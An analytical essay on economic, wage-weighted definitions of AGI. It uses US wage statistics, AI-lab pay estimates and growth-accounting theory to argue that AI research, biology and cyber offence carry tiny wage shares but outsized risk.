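# The small wage share of AI research, biology and cyber offence, and their weight in AI risk

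## What economic definitions of AGI count, and the objection to them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system about as capable as people across most cognitive work. Several AI companies intend to build one, but researchers, investors and governments disagree about when that will happen, how dangerous it will be, and what would count as AGI. Under economic definitions, AGI arrives when machines can do most or all of the work that people do for pay.

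People who study the risks of AI pay special attention to AI research, biology laboratory work and cyber offence (breaking into computer systems). AI that improves AI could speed up all later progress, and skill in biology or cyber offence could help someone start a pandemic or disable a power grid. The three fields together account for well under a few per cent of wages, so a definition that measures AI by paid work gives them almost no weight. Critics conclude that such definitions are a poor guide to danger.

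### OpenAI's charter and the researcher surveys

The best-known economic definition comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter, which equates AGI with "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, which is still on the company's website, the systems must work with little supervision and do most work of economic value better than people, not merely as well.

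One of OpenAI's safety promises depends on this definition. The company undertook to stop competing with a careful rival project and start helping it if that project came close to AGI first. It gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. OpenAI also expected AI to have broad effects on society before AGI, so it did not treat AGI as the point where consequences begin. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a later statement of aims by its chief executive, keeps the mission that AGI should benefit all of humanity but omits the economic wording. It discusses AI-assisted pathogens and the growing cyber skills of AI models as problems in their own right.

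Surveys of AI researchers use two related concepts. High-level machine intelligence arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour arrives when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported when 352 machine-learning researchers expected each to arrive. Grace, Stewart and colleagues repeated the survey in autumn 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), and received 1,714 answers about high-level machine intelligence and 774 about full automation of labour. They told respondents to ignore work where being human matters in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to consider whether machines could do the work, not whether people would adopt them.

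Respondents put the automation of all occupations more than sixty years after the automation of all tasks, although an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks and the two dates should nearly coincide. Grace and colleagues do not know why. They guess, among other things, that some people pictured physical labour when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", and that some answered about adoption despite the instruction. Even a careful economic definition therefore leaves a good deal to the reader's interpretation.

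### Why "most" needs weights

One counterexample is enough to show that machines can't do *every* task. Whether they can do "most" tasks is harder to test, because the answer depends on how the tasks are weighted. Suppose an AI system can do 600 of an economy's 1,000 kinds of task, or 60 per cent. Those tasks may make up only 30 per cent of the hours people work if they are seldom needed, and only 20 per cent of what employers spend on wages if they also pay badly. The charter does not specify which percentage matters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, also objects that it is unclear which tasks qualify and how much "most" is, but it adopts a very similar definition.

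Wages are the natural weight, since they are the price that employers put on work. A wage-weighted score S for an AI system is then

S = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

Here wᵢ is the wage share of task i, which is the pay people receive for doing it divided by the total pay of all workers, and aᵢ is 1 if the AI system can do the task at or above human level and 0 otherwise. The shares sum to 1, so S runs from 0 (the system can do no paid task) to 1 (it can do all of them), and "most" means S > 0.5. When a system masters one more task, S rises by that task's wage share, regardless of what else the new skill makes possible.

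S also depends on whether it is scored by task or by whole occupation. If AI could do 80 per cent of the work in every occupation but could not finish the job in any of them, S would be 0.8 by task and zero by occupation. The two methods are sure to agree only when AI can do every task or none, so a reported percentage between those extremes may depend on which one was used.

Several writers have specified what the charter leaves undefined. Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), written for Open Philanthropy, the funder he then led, sets the threshold at AI that could do work accounting for more than half of world wages or a majority of the world's full-time jobs. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, hosts Tom Davidson's 2023 study of takeoff, which measures the time from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive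 tasks to AI that could automate all of them. *AGI*, a short overview by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, uses the term for AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including projects that last months.

| Definition | How much work | Weights | Physical work | Ability or use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, charter | most | none given | not mentioned | ability |
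| Grace and colleagues, high-level machine intelligence | every task | none needed | not excluded | ability, at lower cost than people |
| Karnofsky, wage test | over half | wages or jobs in 2016 | not excluded | ability, at similar cost to people |
| Coefficient Giving, Davidson's study | 20% to 100% | economic value in 2020 | excluded | ability, with enough computing power to replace everyone doing the task |
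| METR | vast majority | none given | excluded | unclear |

Labour researchers have also built working versions. *The Iceberg Index* (2025), a tool for workforce planning, adds up the wage value of the tasks that AI can technically perform. It counts a skill as automatable once tools exist that a language model can use for the relevant tasks. This is a generous criterion for setting aᵢ to 1, because a tool can exist that no model uses well.

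### Tractors and the choice of year

More than half of the people of England once worked in agriculture, and machines now do most of what those people did. ParrotRobot (2025), in *ParrotRobot's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that if work is weighted by that old economy, farm machinery outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Yet nobody calls a tractor AGI. Requiring autonomy doesn't solve this, because a self-driving tractor would meet the requirement and still not be AGI. The problem is the weights, because once machines had taken over farm work, people moved to other jobs and the wages moved with them.

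ParrotRobot therefore proposed measuring after the economy adjusts, so that AGI would be AI that could still do more than half of all valuable work once people had found new things to do. Another user, robo, disagreed and preferred to use today's values. Robo's example was someone in 1800 who wants to know how much mechanised farming will matter and asks people in 2025 what share of their economy it makes up. They give a tiny figure, as they do for top hats, and the questioner concludes that neither will matter. ParrotRobot replied that, by today's values, fifty years of ordinary software could add up to AGI without anyone noticing it arrive.

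The computer scientist Julian Togelius thinks this problem invalidates the whole approach. He argued in *On the "economic definition" of AGI* (2024) that people have always responded to automation by inventing work nobody could have imagined beforehand, and that it makes little sense to expect a technology to beat them at work they invent in response to it. He added that the same language model would score close to nothing by the wages of the distant past if it were sent there, because it could not sow a field or milk a cow.

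A definition with moving weights may therefore never be met, while one with fixed weights may be met after a long run of unremarkable progress. Karnofsky and Davidson both fixed the year, which is the only real option for anyone who wants a figure today, since nobody can list the wages of jobs that do not exist yet. As a result, S describes how much of one year's economy AI could take over, not how large a part AI will play in the economy that follows, and a high S is compatible with nearly everyone having a job. The story of the questioner from 1800 also illustrates the objection about AI research, biology and cyber offence, which is that something can have a tiny share of the economy and still be enormously important.

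### Physical work, and ability against use

The charter's phrase covers manual work such as plumbing as well as cognitive work such as accounting. Leaving manual work out, as Davidson and METR do, raises the wage share of every remaining field. If manual work earned 40 per cent of all wages, a field that earned 2 per cent of the total would earn 3.3 per cent of the rest, so a tiny field would still have little weight. Excluding manual work matters more for biology, where part of the work is growing cells and handling samples. A score that counts only cognitive work omits that part, although a person following AI instructions might be able to do it.

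The arrival date of AGI can shift by decades depending on whether the definition concerns ability or actual use. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages: a system with the capability exists, organisations deploy it widely, and society measurably changes. They note that after American factories first adopted electric power, the gains took two to four decades to show across whole sectors, though they doubt that software will take as long. For safety they recommend watching capability, because a dangerous skill can do harm long before wide deployment, whereas labour policy can wait for observed effects.

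Some definitions of AGI depend only on economic results. METR mentions versions that require $100 billion in profits or world economic growth of 10 per cent a year, and no laboratory test could show that a system meets either. A measure of how much AI is used could also stay below 100 per cent permanently, even if AI could do all economically valuable work. Restrepo (2025), an economist at Yale, takes AGI to mean that computing power can do all such work, and shows in his model that people may still keep some "supplementary" work, his word for tasks that growth does not depend on.

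### What speaks for an economic definition

An economic definition ties the vague idea of AGI to something people can measure and care about. An employer can tell whether a machine does a bookkeeper's job for less than a bookkeeper's pay, whereas arguments over whether it is intelligent or conscious tend to go unresolved. National statistics record pay by occupation, so each occupation's weight comes from what millions of employers spend rather than from the preferences of AI researchers, who might well consider their own field the most important. Most people will also experience the technology through its effects on jobs and incomes.

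An economic definition of AGI is also hard to satisfy by accident. According to Sarma and colleagues, leading AI tests often stop being informative within two years because models reach the top marks. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to compare whether five families of AGI definition would support the claim that AGI had already arrived. Definitions based on test performance allowed the claim. Economic definitions left it undecided, because evidence that AI was substituting for labour was lacking. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone and asks for independent checks, so the result is more an illustration than a finding, but a wage-based standard does require a company to show that its system does the work.

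AI that can do a wide range of work may also be very capable in particular fields. Karnofsky expected that AI able to do the tasks behind half of world wages would far surpass people in at least some domains. If so, a high score on an economic measure would be a reasonable warning of risk, even if its author had not considered weapons or AI research.

### The objection

Suppose an economy has a wage bill of 1,000, with 530 going to office and sales work, 450 to manual and care work, and 20 to AI research, biology laboratories and cyber offence. An AI system that can do all of the office and sales work and nothing else scores 0.53, which counts as "most". If it is no help to an AI laboratory or a weapon maker, the risk of catastrophe is about the same as before. A system that can do only the work in the three small fields, but all of it, scores 0.02, even though it could conduct AI research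 by itself, help someone design a pathogen and break into a power grid.

Karnofsky guarded against half of this in 2016. He called an AI system "transformative" if it could bring about a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, and passing any one of three tests was enough. The first was the wage test. The second was AI that could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that brings about such a change. The third was AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, with an effect of that size. He added the alternatives to the wage test because the impact might come from a relatively small number of domains. He also thought that AI which passed the wage test would probably pass another. On his view, a high wage score suggests danger but a low one does not show safety, and the imaginary office system above is unlikely to exist.

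In 2021 Karnofsky went further and put automated science at the centre. *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* defines PASTA, or "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", as one or more AI systems that can together do all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. He reasoned that the rate of innovation is limited by the supply of human minds, which grows slowly. Automated researchers would remove that limit because they can copy themselves, and some of the copies can look for cheaper ways to run more. He thought this "something narrower" than AGI would be more than enough to make the century the most important in history, and he listed devastating bioweapons and AI systems that hack critical infrastructure among its dangers. PASTA is still much broader than AI research, biology and cyber offence, since it covers all of science and engineering.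 Karnofsky did not base his argument on wages, but like the objectors he defined the milestone by what a capability would set off.

The closest recent statement is from Sarma and colleagues, who write that dangerous capabilities "may precede AGI under any definition" and name cybersecurity, biological research and persuasion. They also allow that a system could count as AGI in economic terms but lack the ability to pursue its own goals, an ability that worries safety researchers. These are short remarks in a survey of the forecasting literature, and they rest more on how AI companies have arranged their safety rules than on any test. Language models drafted most of the survey's text, with the researchers directing and checking the work. METR says more cautiously that the same risks could emerge from systems short of AGI, but "to lesser degrees", which suggests that danger grows with generality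 and that a broad measure would reflect some of that danger.

Set out step by step, the objection has four premises and a conclusion.

1. AI research, biology laboratory work and cyber offence account for a tiny share of all wages. The next section puts figures on this, and the one after it asks what a wage measures in the first place.
2. Skill in these fields has more effect than any other skill on the speed of takeoff and on the chance of catastrophe. The section on AI research takes up the speed of takeoff and the section on biology and cyber offence the chance of catastrophe. Between them comes the opposing case, that automating ordinary work matters more.
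3. AI can become very good at these fields without becoming good at most other paid work, and the other way round. If abilities arrive together, S rises along with the danger and does its job as a warning. The same three sections bear on this.
4. People rely on economic definitions when they decide how much to worry. If companies and governments already watch the dangerous skills directly, a misleading definition does little harm. The sections on safety thresholds and on forecasts look at who uses what, and a later one asks whether other weights would do better.

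A wage-weighted measure can stay low while the danger is high, or rise while the danger is unchanged, so people who use it to decide when to act will get the timing wrong.

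## How small the wage shares are

Official statistics have no category called AI research or cyber offence, but American wage data are detailed enough to estimate both. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, a US government agency, asks employers how many people they employ in each of about 830 occupations and what they pay them. Its *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) gives a total of 155,495,730 jobs in May 2025, at a mean annual wage of $69,770. The national wage bill was therefore about $10.85 trillion.

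For example, the survey counted 190,650 information security analysts with a mean wage of $132,510, so their wage bill was $25.3 billion, or 0.23 per cent of all wages. The table shows the same calculation for the occupations closest to the three domains.

| Domain | Occupation | Jobs | Mean wage | Wage bill | Share of all wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | Computer and information research scientists | 37,200 | $153,930 | $5.7bn | 0.053% |
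| AI research, in part | Data scientists | 262,440 | $126,800 | $33.3bn | 0.307% |
| AI research, in part | Software developers | 1,687,890 | $148,100 | $250.0bn | 2.304% |
| Biology | Microbiologists | 18,940 | $97,600 | $1.8bn | 0.017% |
| Biology | Biochemists and biophysicists | 33,830 | $129,840 | $4.4bn | 0.040% |
| Biology | Medical scientists, except epidemiologists | 172,340 | $116,840 | $20.1bn | 0.186% |
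| Biology | Biological technicians | 69,620 | $61,380 | $4.3bn | 0.039% |
| Cyber | Information security analysts | 190,650 | $132,510 | $25.3bn | 0.233% |
| All | All occupations | 155,495,730 | $69,770 | $10,849bn | 100% |

Software developers earn far more in total than everyone else in the table, and most of them do not work on AI research. The other listed occupations together earn $95 billion, or 0.9 per cent of all wages, which is less than the $101 billion that elementary school teachers earn.

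The shares in the table are probably a little too low. The Bureau works out most annual wages by multiplying hourly pay by 2,080 hours, a full working year, but its job count includes part-timers. Multiplying jobs by the mean wage therefore counts a part-time shop assistant as earning a full-time income. Part-time work is probably more common in shops and restaurants than in laboratories, so this inflates the $10.85 trillion total more than it inflates wages in research. If the true total were 10 per cent smaller, each share would rise by about a ninth.

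### Who counts as an AI researcher

Computer and information research scientists are the nearest official match for AI researchers, but not a close one. Their work covers machine learning, but also the design of programming languages and robots. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer and Information Research Scientists*, the federal government employed 29 per cent of them in 2024, and software publishers only 6 per cent. Their median pay is $237,990 at software publishers and $123,340 in the federal government.

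Trends in jobs and pay are also weaker than one would expect for an occupation at the centre of an AI boom. WageDex's *Computer and Information Research Scientists Salary*, which republishes the survey year by year, shows the number of jobs falling from 38,480 in May 2024 to 37,200 in May 2025. Median pay rose 14 per cent between 2019 and 2025, compared with 24.5 per cent for the typical occupation.

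Many of the people who build frontier AI systems probably appear in other rows. In its methods handbook chapter on this survey, *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics tells employers to classify people by the work they do, whatever their training. When a job combines two occupations, the employer reports the one that needs more skill. An engineer who writes software for training a model could reasonably count as a software developer, and someone who prepares the training data as a data scientist. Two companies might report the same job differently.

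The research organisation Epoch AI ran into the same difficulty when it looked for a way to track how much of AI research machines can do. Economists who study automation usually turn to O\*NET, a database of the tasks in about 1,000 American jobs. In *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), Epoch AI argues that O\*NET's descriptions are far too broad. The first task listed for computer and information research scientists is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could describe most of what any programmer does. Epoch AI drew up its own list of more than sixty tasks at AI companies, such as watching a training run and catching problems as they appear, and rated how far current AI automates each one. It attached no wages to the tasks, so the list cannot yet supply the weights for a wage-weighted score.

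Estimating the wage share of AI research therefore requires guessing how many developers and data scientists work on it. Counting only the research scientists gives 0.05 per cent of all wages. Adding one in ten data scientists and one in ten software developers brings the total to about 232,000 people and 0.31 per cent. No source gives the one-in-ten figure, which is meant to be generous, since the best-known AI laboratories employ only a few thousand people each. Every further tenth of the country's software developers would add 0.23 percentage points. Including all software developers and data scientists gives 2.66 per cent, which is an upper limit rather than an estimate.

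### Biology and cyber offence

Microbiologists and biochemists are the scientists most likely to have the knowledge that worries people who study biological weapons. Together they earn 0.06 per cent of all wages. Adding medical scientists and biological technicians raises the share to 0.28 per cent. Medical scientists account for two thirds of this wider total, although much medical research does not involve dangerous microbes. Including other biological scientists, who earn $5.9 billion, and university teachers of biology, who earn $5.2 billion, brings the share to 0.38 per cent.

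Biological technicians do much of the practical work that a written protocol requires. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Biological Technicians* describes them as helping scientists set up laboratories, make observations and collect data. They earn less than the average American worker and together receive 0.04 per cent of wages. Their number is uncertain. The survey found 69,620 of them, but *Biological technicians* on Data USA, a website that presents public statistics, gives 33,065 for 2024. Using the smaller figure would lower the biology share by only 0.02 of a percentage point.

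Cyber offence is the hardest domain to find in the data because the survey has no category for people who break into computer systems. The closest category is information security analysts, most of whom defend systems. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Information Security Analysts* lists duties such as monitoring networks for breaches, maintaining firewalls and preparing recovery plans. It also lists checking systems for vulnerabilities, which requires some of an attacker's skills.

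If a tenth of analysts' pay goes to work that resembles an attacker's, which is again a guess, offence accounts for 0.02 per cent of wages. Counting all of their pay gives 0.23 per cent. Some penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their systems and report the weaknesses, may be in the catch-all category "computer occupations, all other", which has 435,370 jobs at a mean wage of $122,230. Adding that whole category raises the upper limit to 0.72 per cent, though nearly everyone in it probably does something else.

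| Domain | Narrow count | Wide count | Outer limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | 0.05% | 0.31% | 2.66% |
| Biology | 0.06% | 0.28% | 0.38% |
| Cyber offence | 0.02% | 0.23% | 0.72% |
| All three | 0.1% | 0.8% | 3.8% |

The wide count is about six times the narrow one, and the outer limit is about 28 times the narrow one. Classification therefore greatly affects the estimated size of these fields, but it matters much less to the argument, because even the wide count is below the wage share of fast food and counter workers (about 1.2 per cent). The share exceeds 3 per cent only if every software developer in the United States counts as an AI researcher.

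Job growth will not make these shares large soon. The Bureau expects the number of information security analysts to rise by 21 per cent between 2025 and 2035, against 3 per cent for all occupations. If their relative pay stays the same, that would raise their share of wages from 0.23 to 0.27 per cent.

### What the survey leaves out

The survey covers people on the payroll of American employers outside farming. It omits military occupations, the self-employed, partners in unincorporated firms, people who work for private households and most of agriculture. It counts civilians in the executive branch of the federal government, but not staff of Congress or the courts.

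The exclusion of the military matters most for cyber offence, because soldiers who attack foreign networks are part of that workforce. The data also omit self-employed security consultants and people who sell newly discovered software flaws on their own account. Criminals such as ransomware gangs are missing too, because the Bureau draws its sample mainly from state unemployment insurance files, and criminal groups do not register for that insurance.

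No table lists the pay that the survey misses, but we can work out how much it would take to change the shares. One per cent of the national wage bill is about $108 billion. To add one percentage point to the cyber share, the survey would have to have missed about 820,000 attackers earning a security analyst's wage, more than four times the number of analysts it found. Most of the other people it omits are farm workers, household staff and the self-employed in ordinary trades. Including them would raise the total wage bill and lower all three shares.

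Another weakness is that the May 2025 estimates combine six rounds of data collection, the earliest from November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released. The Bureau adjusts the older wages to May 2025, but it acknowledges that sudden changes in staffing or pay show up only gradually. This makes little difference in most occupations, but the figures for AI research may be well behind because companies have been hiring quickly and bidding for each other's staff.

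These figures cover only the United States, whereas Karnofsky's 2016 wage test used world wages. The leading AI companies and much of the best-paid medical research are in the United States, so the three domains' share of world wages is probably even smaller.

### Shares, bonuses and the payrolls of AI laboratories

The most serious omission for AI research is pay in company shares. Employers who fill in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' wage survey (OEWS) can consult *OEWS Pay Terms*, a list of what counts as a wage. Commissions, tips and bonuses tied to output count, but stock bonuses, profit-sharing, year-end bonuses and other bonuses unrelated to output do not.

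Leaving out stock awards barely affects an estimate of what teachers or nurses earn, but it omits most of the pay at an AI laboratory. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee*, which relays figures from the *Wall Street Journal*, puts OpenAI's 2025 staff at roughly 4,000 people, so the stock awards alone came to about $6 billion. That is more than the $5.7 billion the survey records as the combined wages of all computer and information research scientists in the United States.

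*Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's British subsidiary had an average of 110 employees and total staff costs of £258 million. About £87 million of this was salaries and £168 million was share awards, according to *OpenAI英国员工去年人均薪酬逾230万英镑 近七成为股权奖励* (Eastmoney, 2026), a Chinese report on the subsidiary's accounts. Shares thus made up about two thirds of pay.

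If that ratio held across the company, each employee received about $780,000 in cash in addition to $1.5 million in stock. OpenAI's total pay for 2025 would then be about $9 billion, or 0.08 per cent of the American wage bill, and the survey's rules would exclude at least two thirds of it. The British office may have a larger share of highly paid researchers than the company as a whole, so the true total may differ. The estimate also includes sales, legal and administrative staff, and people outside the United States.

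The survey may not even capture all cash pay. Employers who do not give exact wages put their workers into twelve pay bands, and the top band has no upper limit. In the 2019–20 rounds, that band began at $239,200, so salaries of $250,000 and $900,000 were recorded in the same band.

Payrolls have grown since. According to investor documents cited by NDTV Profit, OpenAI expected its stock awards to rise by about $3 billion a year. That would make them $9 billion in 2026 and, at the British ratio, total pay nearly $14 billion.

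Press coverage of the prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale allows a rough estimate of its payroll. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports revenue of $33 billion for the first nine months of 2026 and revenue per employee of $6.6 million over twelve months. Adding the last quarter of 2025 gives about $35 billion for the twelve months, which implies some 5,300 employees. If they earned as much on average as OpenAI's staff did in 2025, Anthropic's payroll would be about $12 billion a year. This is the least certain of the three payroll estimates because the coverage does not give average pay.

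Together the two companies would then pay about $26 billion in 2026, or 0.24 per cent of the 2025 wage bill. Google, Meta, xAI and others also employ AI researchers, but they do not publish separate payrolls for them. If five companies each paid $13 billion, the total of $65 billion would be 0.6 per cent of all wages. Adding all of it to the wide count, which already includes some of the same salaries, would raise the total for AI research, biology and cyber offence from 0.8 to about 1.4 per cent. Counting pay in company shares therefore makes AI research's part of the wage bill much larger, but it is still small.

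### Wages against the cost of AI research

Wages are also only part of what AI research costs. Laboratories need computing power (compute) to train models and to run the many smaller experiments that show which changes work. Epoch AI found that about 90 per cent of the compute OpenAI used for research in 2024 went on experiments. No comparably detailed figure has appeared for 2025 or 2026. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, September 2026) states that laboratories often devote a large part of their compute to experiments. It lists the division of research spending between people, data and compute among the biggest unknowns, and asks the companies to publish it.

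Company accounts give a rough picture, though they combine research costs with the cost of serving customers. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* describes compute as the company's largest expense. In 2025 Anthropic had $4.59 billion in revenue and an operating loss of $8.06 billion, so its operating costs were about $12.7 billion. Mint's figure of $1.4 million in revenue per employee for the year to September 2025 implies a staff of around 2,000. At OpenAI's average pay, those employees would have cost about $4.6 billion, a little over a third of the total. Compute would then make up most of the rest, and its share would be larger if Anthropic paid less than OpenAI.

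Future commitments are much bigger. According to Mint, Anthropic has signed $900.9 billion of long-term purchase agreements and leases, mostly for compute, with about half due by 2030. That half comes to roughly $100 billion a year from one company, more than the annual wages of everyone in the wide count of all three domains ($90 billion). Much of this compute will serve customers rather than research, and the available figures do not show how much.

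A wage-weighted score gives compute no weight, because spending on compute isn't wages. A measure based on total spending would give AI research several times more weight, but its share would still be small. Spending of $100 billion would be less than a tenth of one per cent of world output, which Mint puts at $118 trillion last year.

### The most that automation could add

An AI system that learned to do all the work in AI research, biology laboratories and cyber offence would raise its wage-weighted score by at most the three fields' combined wage share, which is 0.8 percentage points on the wide count and 0.1 on the narrow one. In the previous section's example economy, these fields accounted for 20 of the 1,000 in total wages, but judging by the survey, 8 would have been closer.

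The shares would still be small if measured against wages for cognitive work alone. If such work accounted for half of all wages, the wide count would at most double, to 1.7 per cent.

The ceiling applies only to pay within the three domains. Skills may carry over to other work, most clearly in programming. A system that could write all the software an AI laboratory needs could probably do much of what the country's other software developers do. Automating all those developers, together with the research scientists and data scientists, would add 2.7 points. However, nearly all of that would come from ordinary software, and a laboratory could keep such a system for its own use without other employers noticing any change.

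Conversely, a system that could do every paid job in the United States except those in the wide count would still score 0.992.

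## What a wage share measures and what it leaves out

A score of 0.992 for a system with no skill in AI research, biology or cyber offence is misleading only if wages understate how much those fields matter. Economists have good reason to trust shares of spending as weights because, under certain conditions, an activity's share of costs equals its effect on output.

### Cost shares as elasticities

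An elasticity is the percentage change in output that follows from a one per cent change in one input. If a bakery keeps its costs as low as it can and spends 2 per cent of them on cleaning, the elasticity of its bread output with respect to cleaning is 0.02, the same as cleaning's share of costs.

To see why, suppose that one per cent more cleaning raised output by 0.05 per cent. It would cost only 0.02 per cent of the budget, so the bakery would gain by hiring more cleaners and fewer of someone else. It would go on doing so until the last hour of cleaning brought in exactly what it cost. In symbols, with Q for output, L for hours of cleaning, w for the hourly wage and p for the price of a loaf,

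elasticity = (∂Q/∂L) × (L/Q) = (w/p) × (L/Q) = wL/pQ

Here ∂Q/∂L is the extra bread from one more hour of cleaning. The bakery hires cleaners until that bread is worth the wage, so ∂Q/∂L equals w/p and the formula gives the share of revenue that goes to cleaners. If the bakery's revenue equals its costs, this is also cleaning's share of costs.

Economists use this step to split a country's growth between labour, capital and productivity, as Hulten (2009) explains in *Growth Accounting*. It lets them work from prices and quantities in the national accounts, without knowing how any firm makes anything. The estimates hold only near the path the economy actually took.

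### Hulten's theorem

Hulten (1978), in *Growth Accounting with Intermediate Inputs*, extended the idea from one firm to a whole economy. Hulten's theorem, as economists now call it, concerns productivity, meaning the output that a firm or country gets from given inputs. To a first approximation,

growth in total output = λ₁g₁ + λ₂g₂ + … + λₙgₙ

Here gᵢ is the log growth in activity i's productivity, and λᵢ is that activity's sales divided by gross domestic product (GDP), the value of all final goods and services. The weights λᵢ add up to more than 1 because firms also sell to each other. Better steelmaking, for example, makes cars cheaper as well as steel.

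If an activity's sales are 0.06 per cent of GDP and its productivity doubles, GDP rises by about 0.04 per cent (the logarithm of 2 is 0.693, and 0.0006 × 0.693 ≈ 0.0004). A country that produced $30 trillion a year would gain about $12 billion.

If an activity's workers become more productive but its other inputs do not, the right weight for estimating the effect on output is the workers' pay divided by GDP, as Baqaee and Farhi (2019) point out in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*. Microbiologists and biochemists earn 0.06 per cent of American wages, and roughly two thirds of GDP goes to labour, so their weight is about 0.04 per cent. Doubling their productivity would raise output by about 0.03 per cent.

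The theorem requires no information about what an activity does or what could replace it. In a competitive economy, the last worker and the last dollar of capital earn the same everywhere, so moving them after a small improvement adds no further gain. This holds if the amounts of labour and capital stay fixed, the change is small, and prices reflect everything that people gain or lose. AI research, biology and cyber offence break one or more of these conditions.

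### Effects that arrive later

Hulten's formula compares output before and after an improvement with the same workers and machines. But higher output also lets a country build more machines, which raise output again. Hulten estimated that productivity explained 34 per cent of US growth between 1948 and 1966 when he ignored this extra capital, and nearly 64 per cent when he included it.

Research has much larger delayed effects than most activities because it produces better ways of doing other things. Suppose a doubling of AI researchers' productivity raised output by 0.04 per cent at once, but also raised productivity growth across the economy by 0.1 percentage points a year. After ten years, output would be about 1 per cent higher, 25 times the immediate gain. The delayed gain would be larger still if better AI also sped up later AI research.

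Wages reflect only some of the future benefits of research. Baqaee and Farhi note that the model also works if bread this year and bread in 2035 count as two different goods. A researcher's pay would then reflect all the later benefits, provided that the people who enjoyed them paid for them. Company shares at AI laboratories reflect some of these benefits, because their value depends on expected profits. But a laboratory can't charge rivals for ideas they copy, or collect the part of the benefit that customers keep, so counting shares as pay reduces the error without removing it.

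### Large changes and poor substitutes

Walmart's sales and the sales of electricity producers are each about 4 per cent of American GDP. Hulten's formula implies that a setback of the same size in either would do the same damage. Baqaee and Farhi use this example to show that the formula works only for small changes. If Walmart closed, people would shop elsewhere, but most of the economy can't run without electricity.

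They also applied a more exact formula to the oil shocks of the 1970s. The simple formula gave a loss of 0.23 per cent of world output, and allowing for how hard oil was to replace raised the estimate to 0.61 per cent. They measured this difficulty by how much oil's share of spending rose as supplies fell, since buyers who could easily have switched to something else would not have spent more of their income on oil.

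Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which shows how readily people switch between two things when their relative price changes. At a value of 1, spending shares never change and Hulten's formula is exact for changes of any size. Below 1, the two things are poor substitutes, and whichever becomes scarcer takes a larger share of spending. The table uses a value of 0.5 for the activity with 0.06 per cent of output.

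| Activity's productivity | Change in total output, Hulten's formula | Change in total output, poor substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | no upper limit | +0.06% |
| Ten times higher | +0.14% | +0.05% |
| Doubled | +0.04% | +0.03% |
| Halved | −0.04% | −0.06% |
| Cut to a hundredth | −0.28% | −5.6% |
| Cut to a thousandth | −0.41% | −37.5% |

The last column is calculated as total output = 1/(0.9994 + 0.0006/x), where x is the activity's new productivity as a multiple of the old. The formula assumes that nobody moves into the failing activity to make up the loss, so it overstates the damage where workers can retrain or firms can import. Still, even when an activity's share is too small for improvements to raise output much, its collapse can reduce output a great deal.

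This matters most for cyber offence, where the aim may be to shut something down. Jones (2026, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*) argues that the features of an economy that slow the benefits of AI may speed up its risks, because breaking one essential part can do great damage. He gives the example of a malicious user who uses AI with superhuman programming skill to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

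The cost also depends on how many firms an attacker disables. Baqaee and Farhi observe that firms can usually replace others in the same industry easily, but one industry can't easily replace another. Customers of a disabled bank can switch to another bank, unless the attack exploited a flaw in software that every bank uses and disabled them all.

### Weak links and shares that grow

Economists call a task a weak link if other tasks depend on it and cannot easily replace it. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model an economy made up entirely of such tasks. Even if machines did all but one of them in unlimited quantities, the remaining task would keep total output finite.

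In their model, task j's share of total cost is

sⱼ = αⱼ × (Yⱼ/Y)^((σ − 1)/σ)

Here Yⱼ is the amount of task j that the economy performs, Y is total output, αⱼ is a fixed number for the task's importance, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. When σ is below 1, the exponent is negative, so a task that falls behind the rest of the economy takes a larger share of costs. If σ is 0.5, a task that starts at 0.06 per cent of costs and never improves will take about 0.6 per cent once every other task is ten times as productive, 5.7 per cent at a hundred times and 37.5 per cent at a thousand times.

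Computing power has grown enormously, yet Jones and Tonetti report that the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent. Industries that were slow to improve, by contrast, took up a growing share of the economy. Baqaee and Farhi calculate that this shift reduced American productivity growth between 1948 and 2014 by 20 percentage points.

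The 2025 wage shares could rise or fall as AI spreads. If AI could do most office work but people still had to handle living cells or decide which experiments to run, those tasks would make up a growing share of total wages. The share going to a task that was automated early would shrink instead, as the share spent on computers did.

Weak links are also a reason to doubt that a small field can transform the economy. Jones and Tonetti calculate the effect of AI doing all the work of software, about 2 per cent of American GDP, with unlimited productivity. Output would rise by about 2 per cent if σ were 0.5, and by less than 1 per cent at their preferred value of 0.3. Their estimate leaves out any help software gives to research, which they add in a later model.

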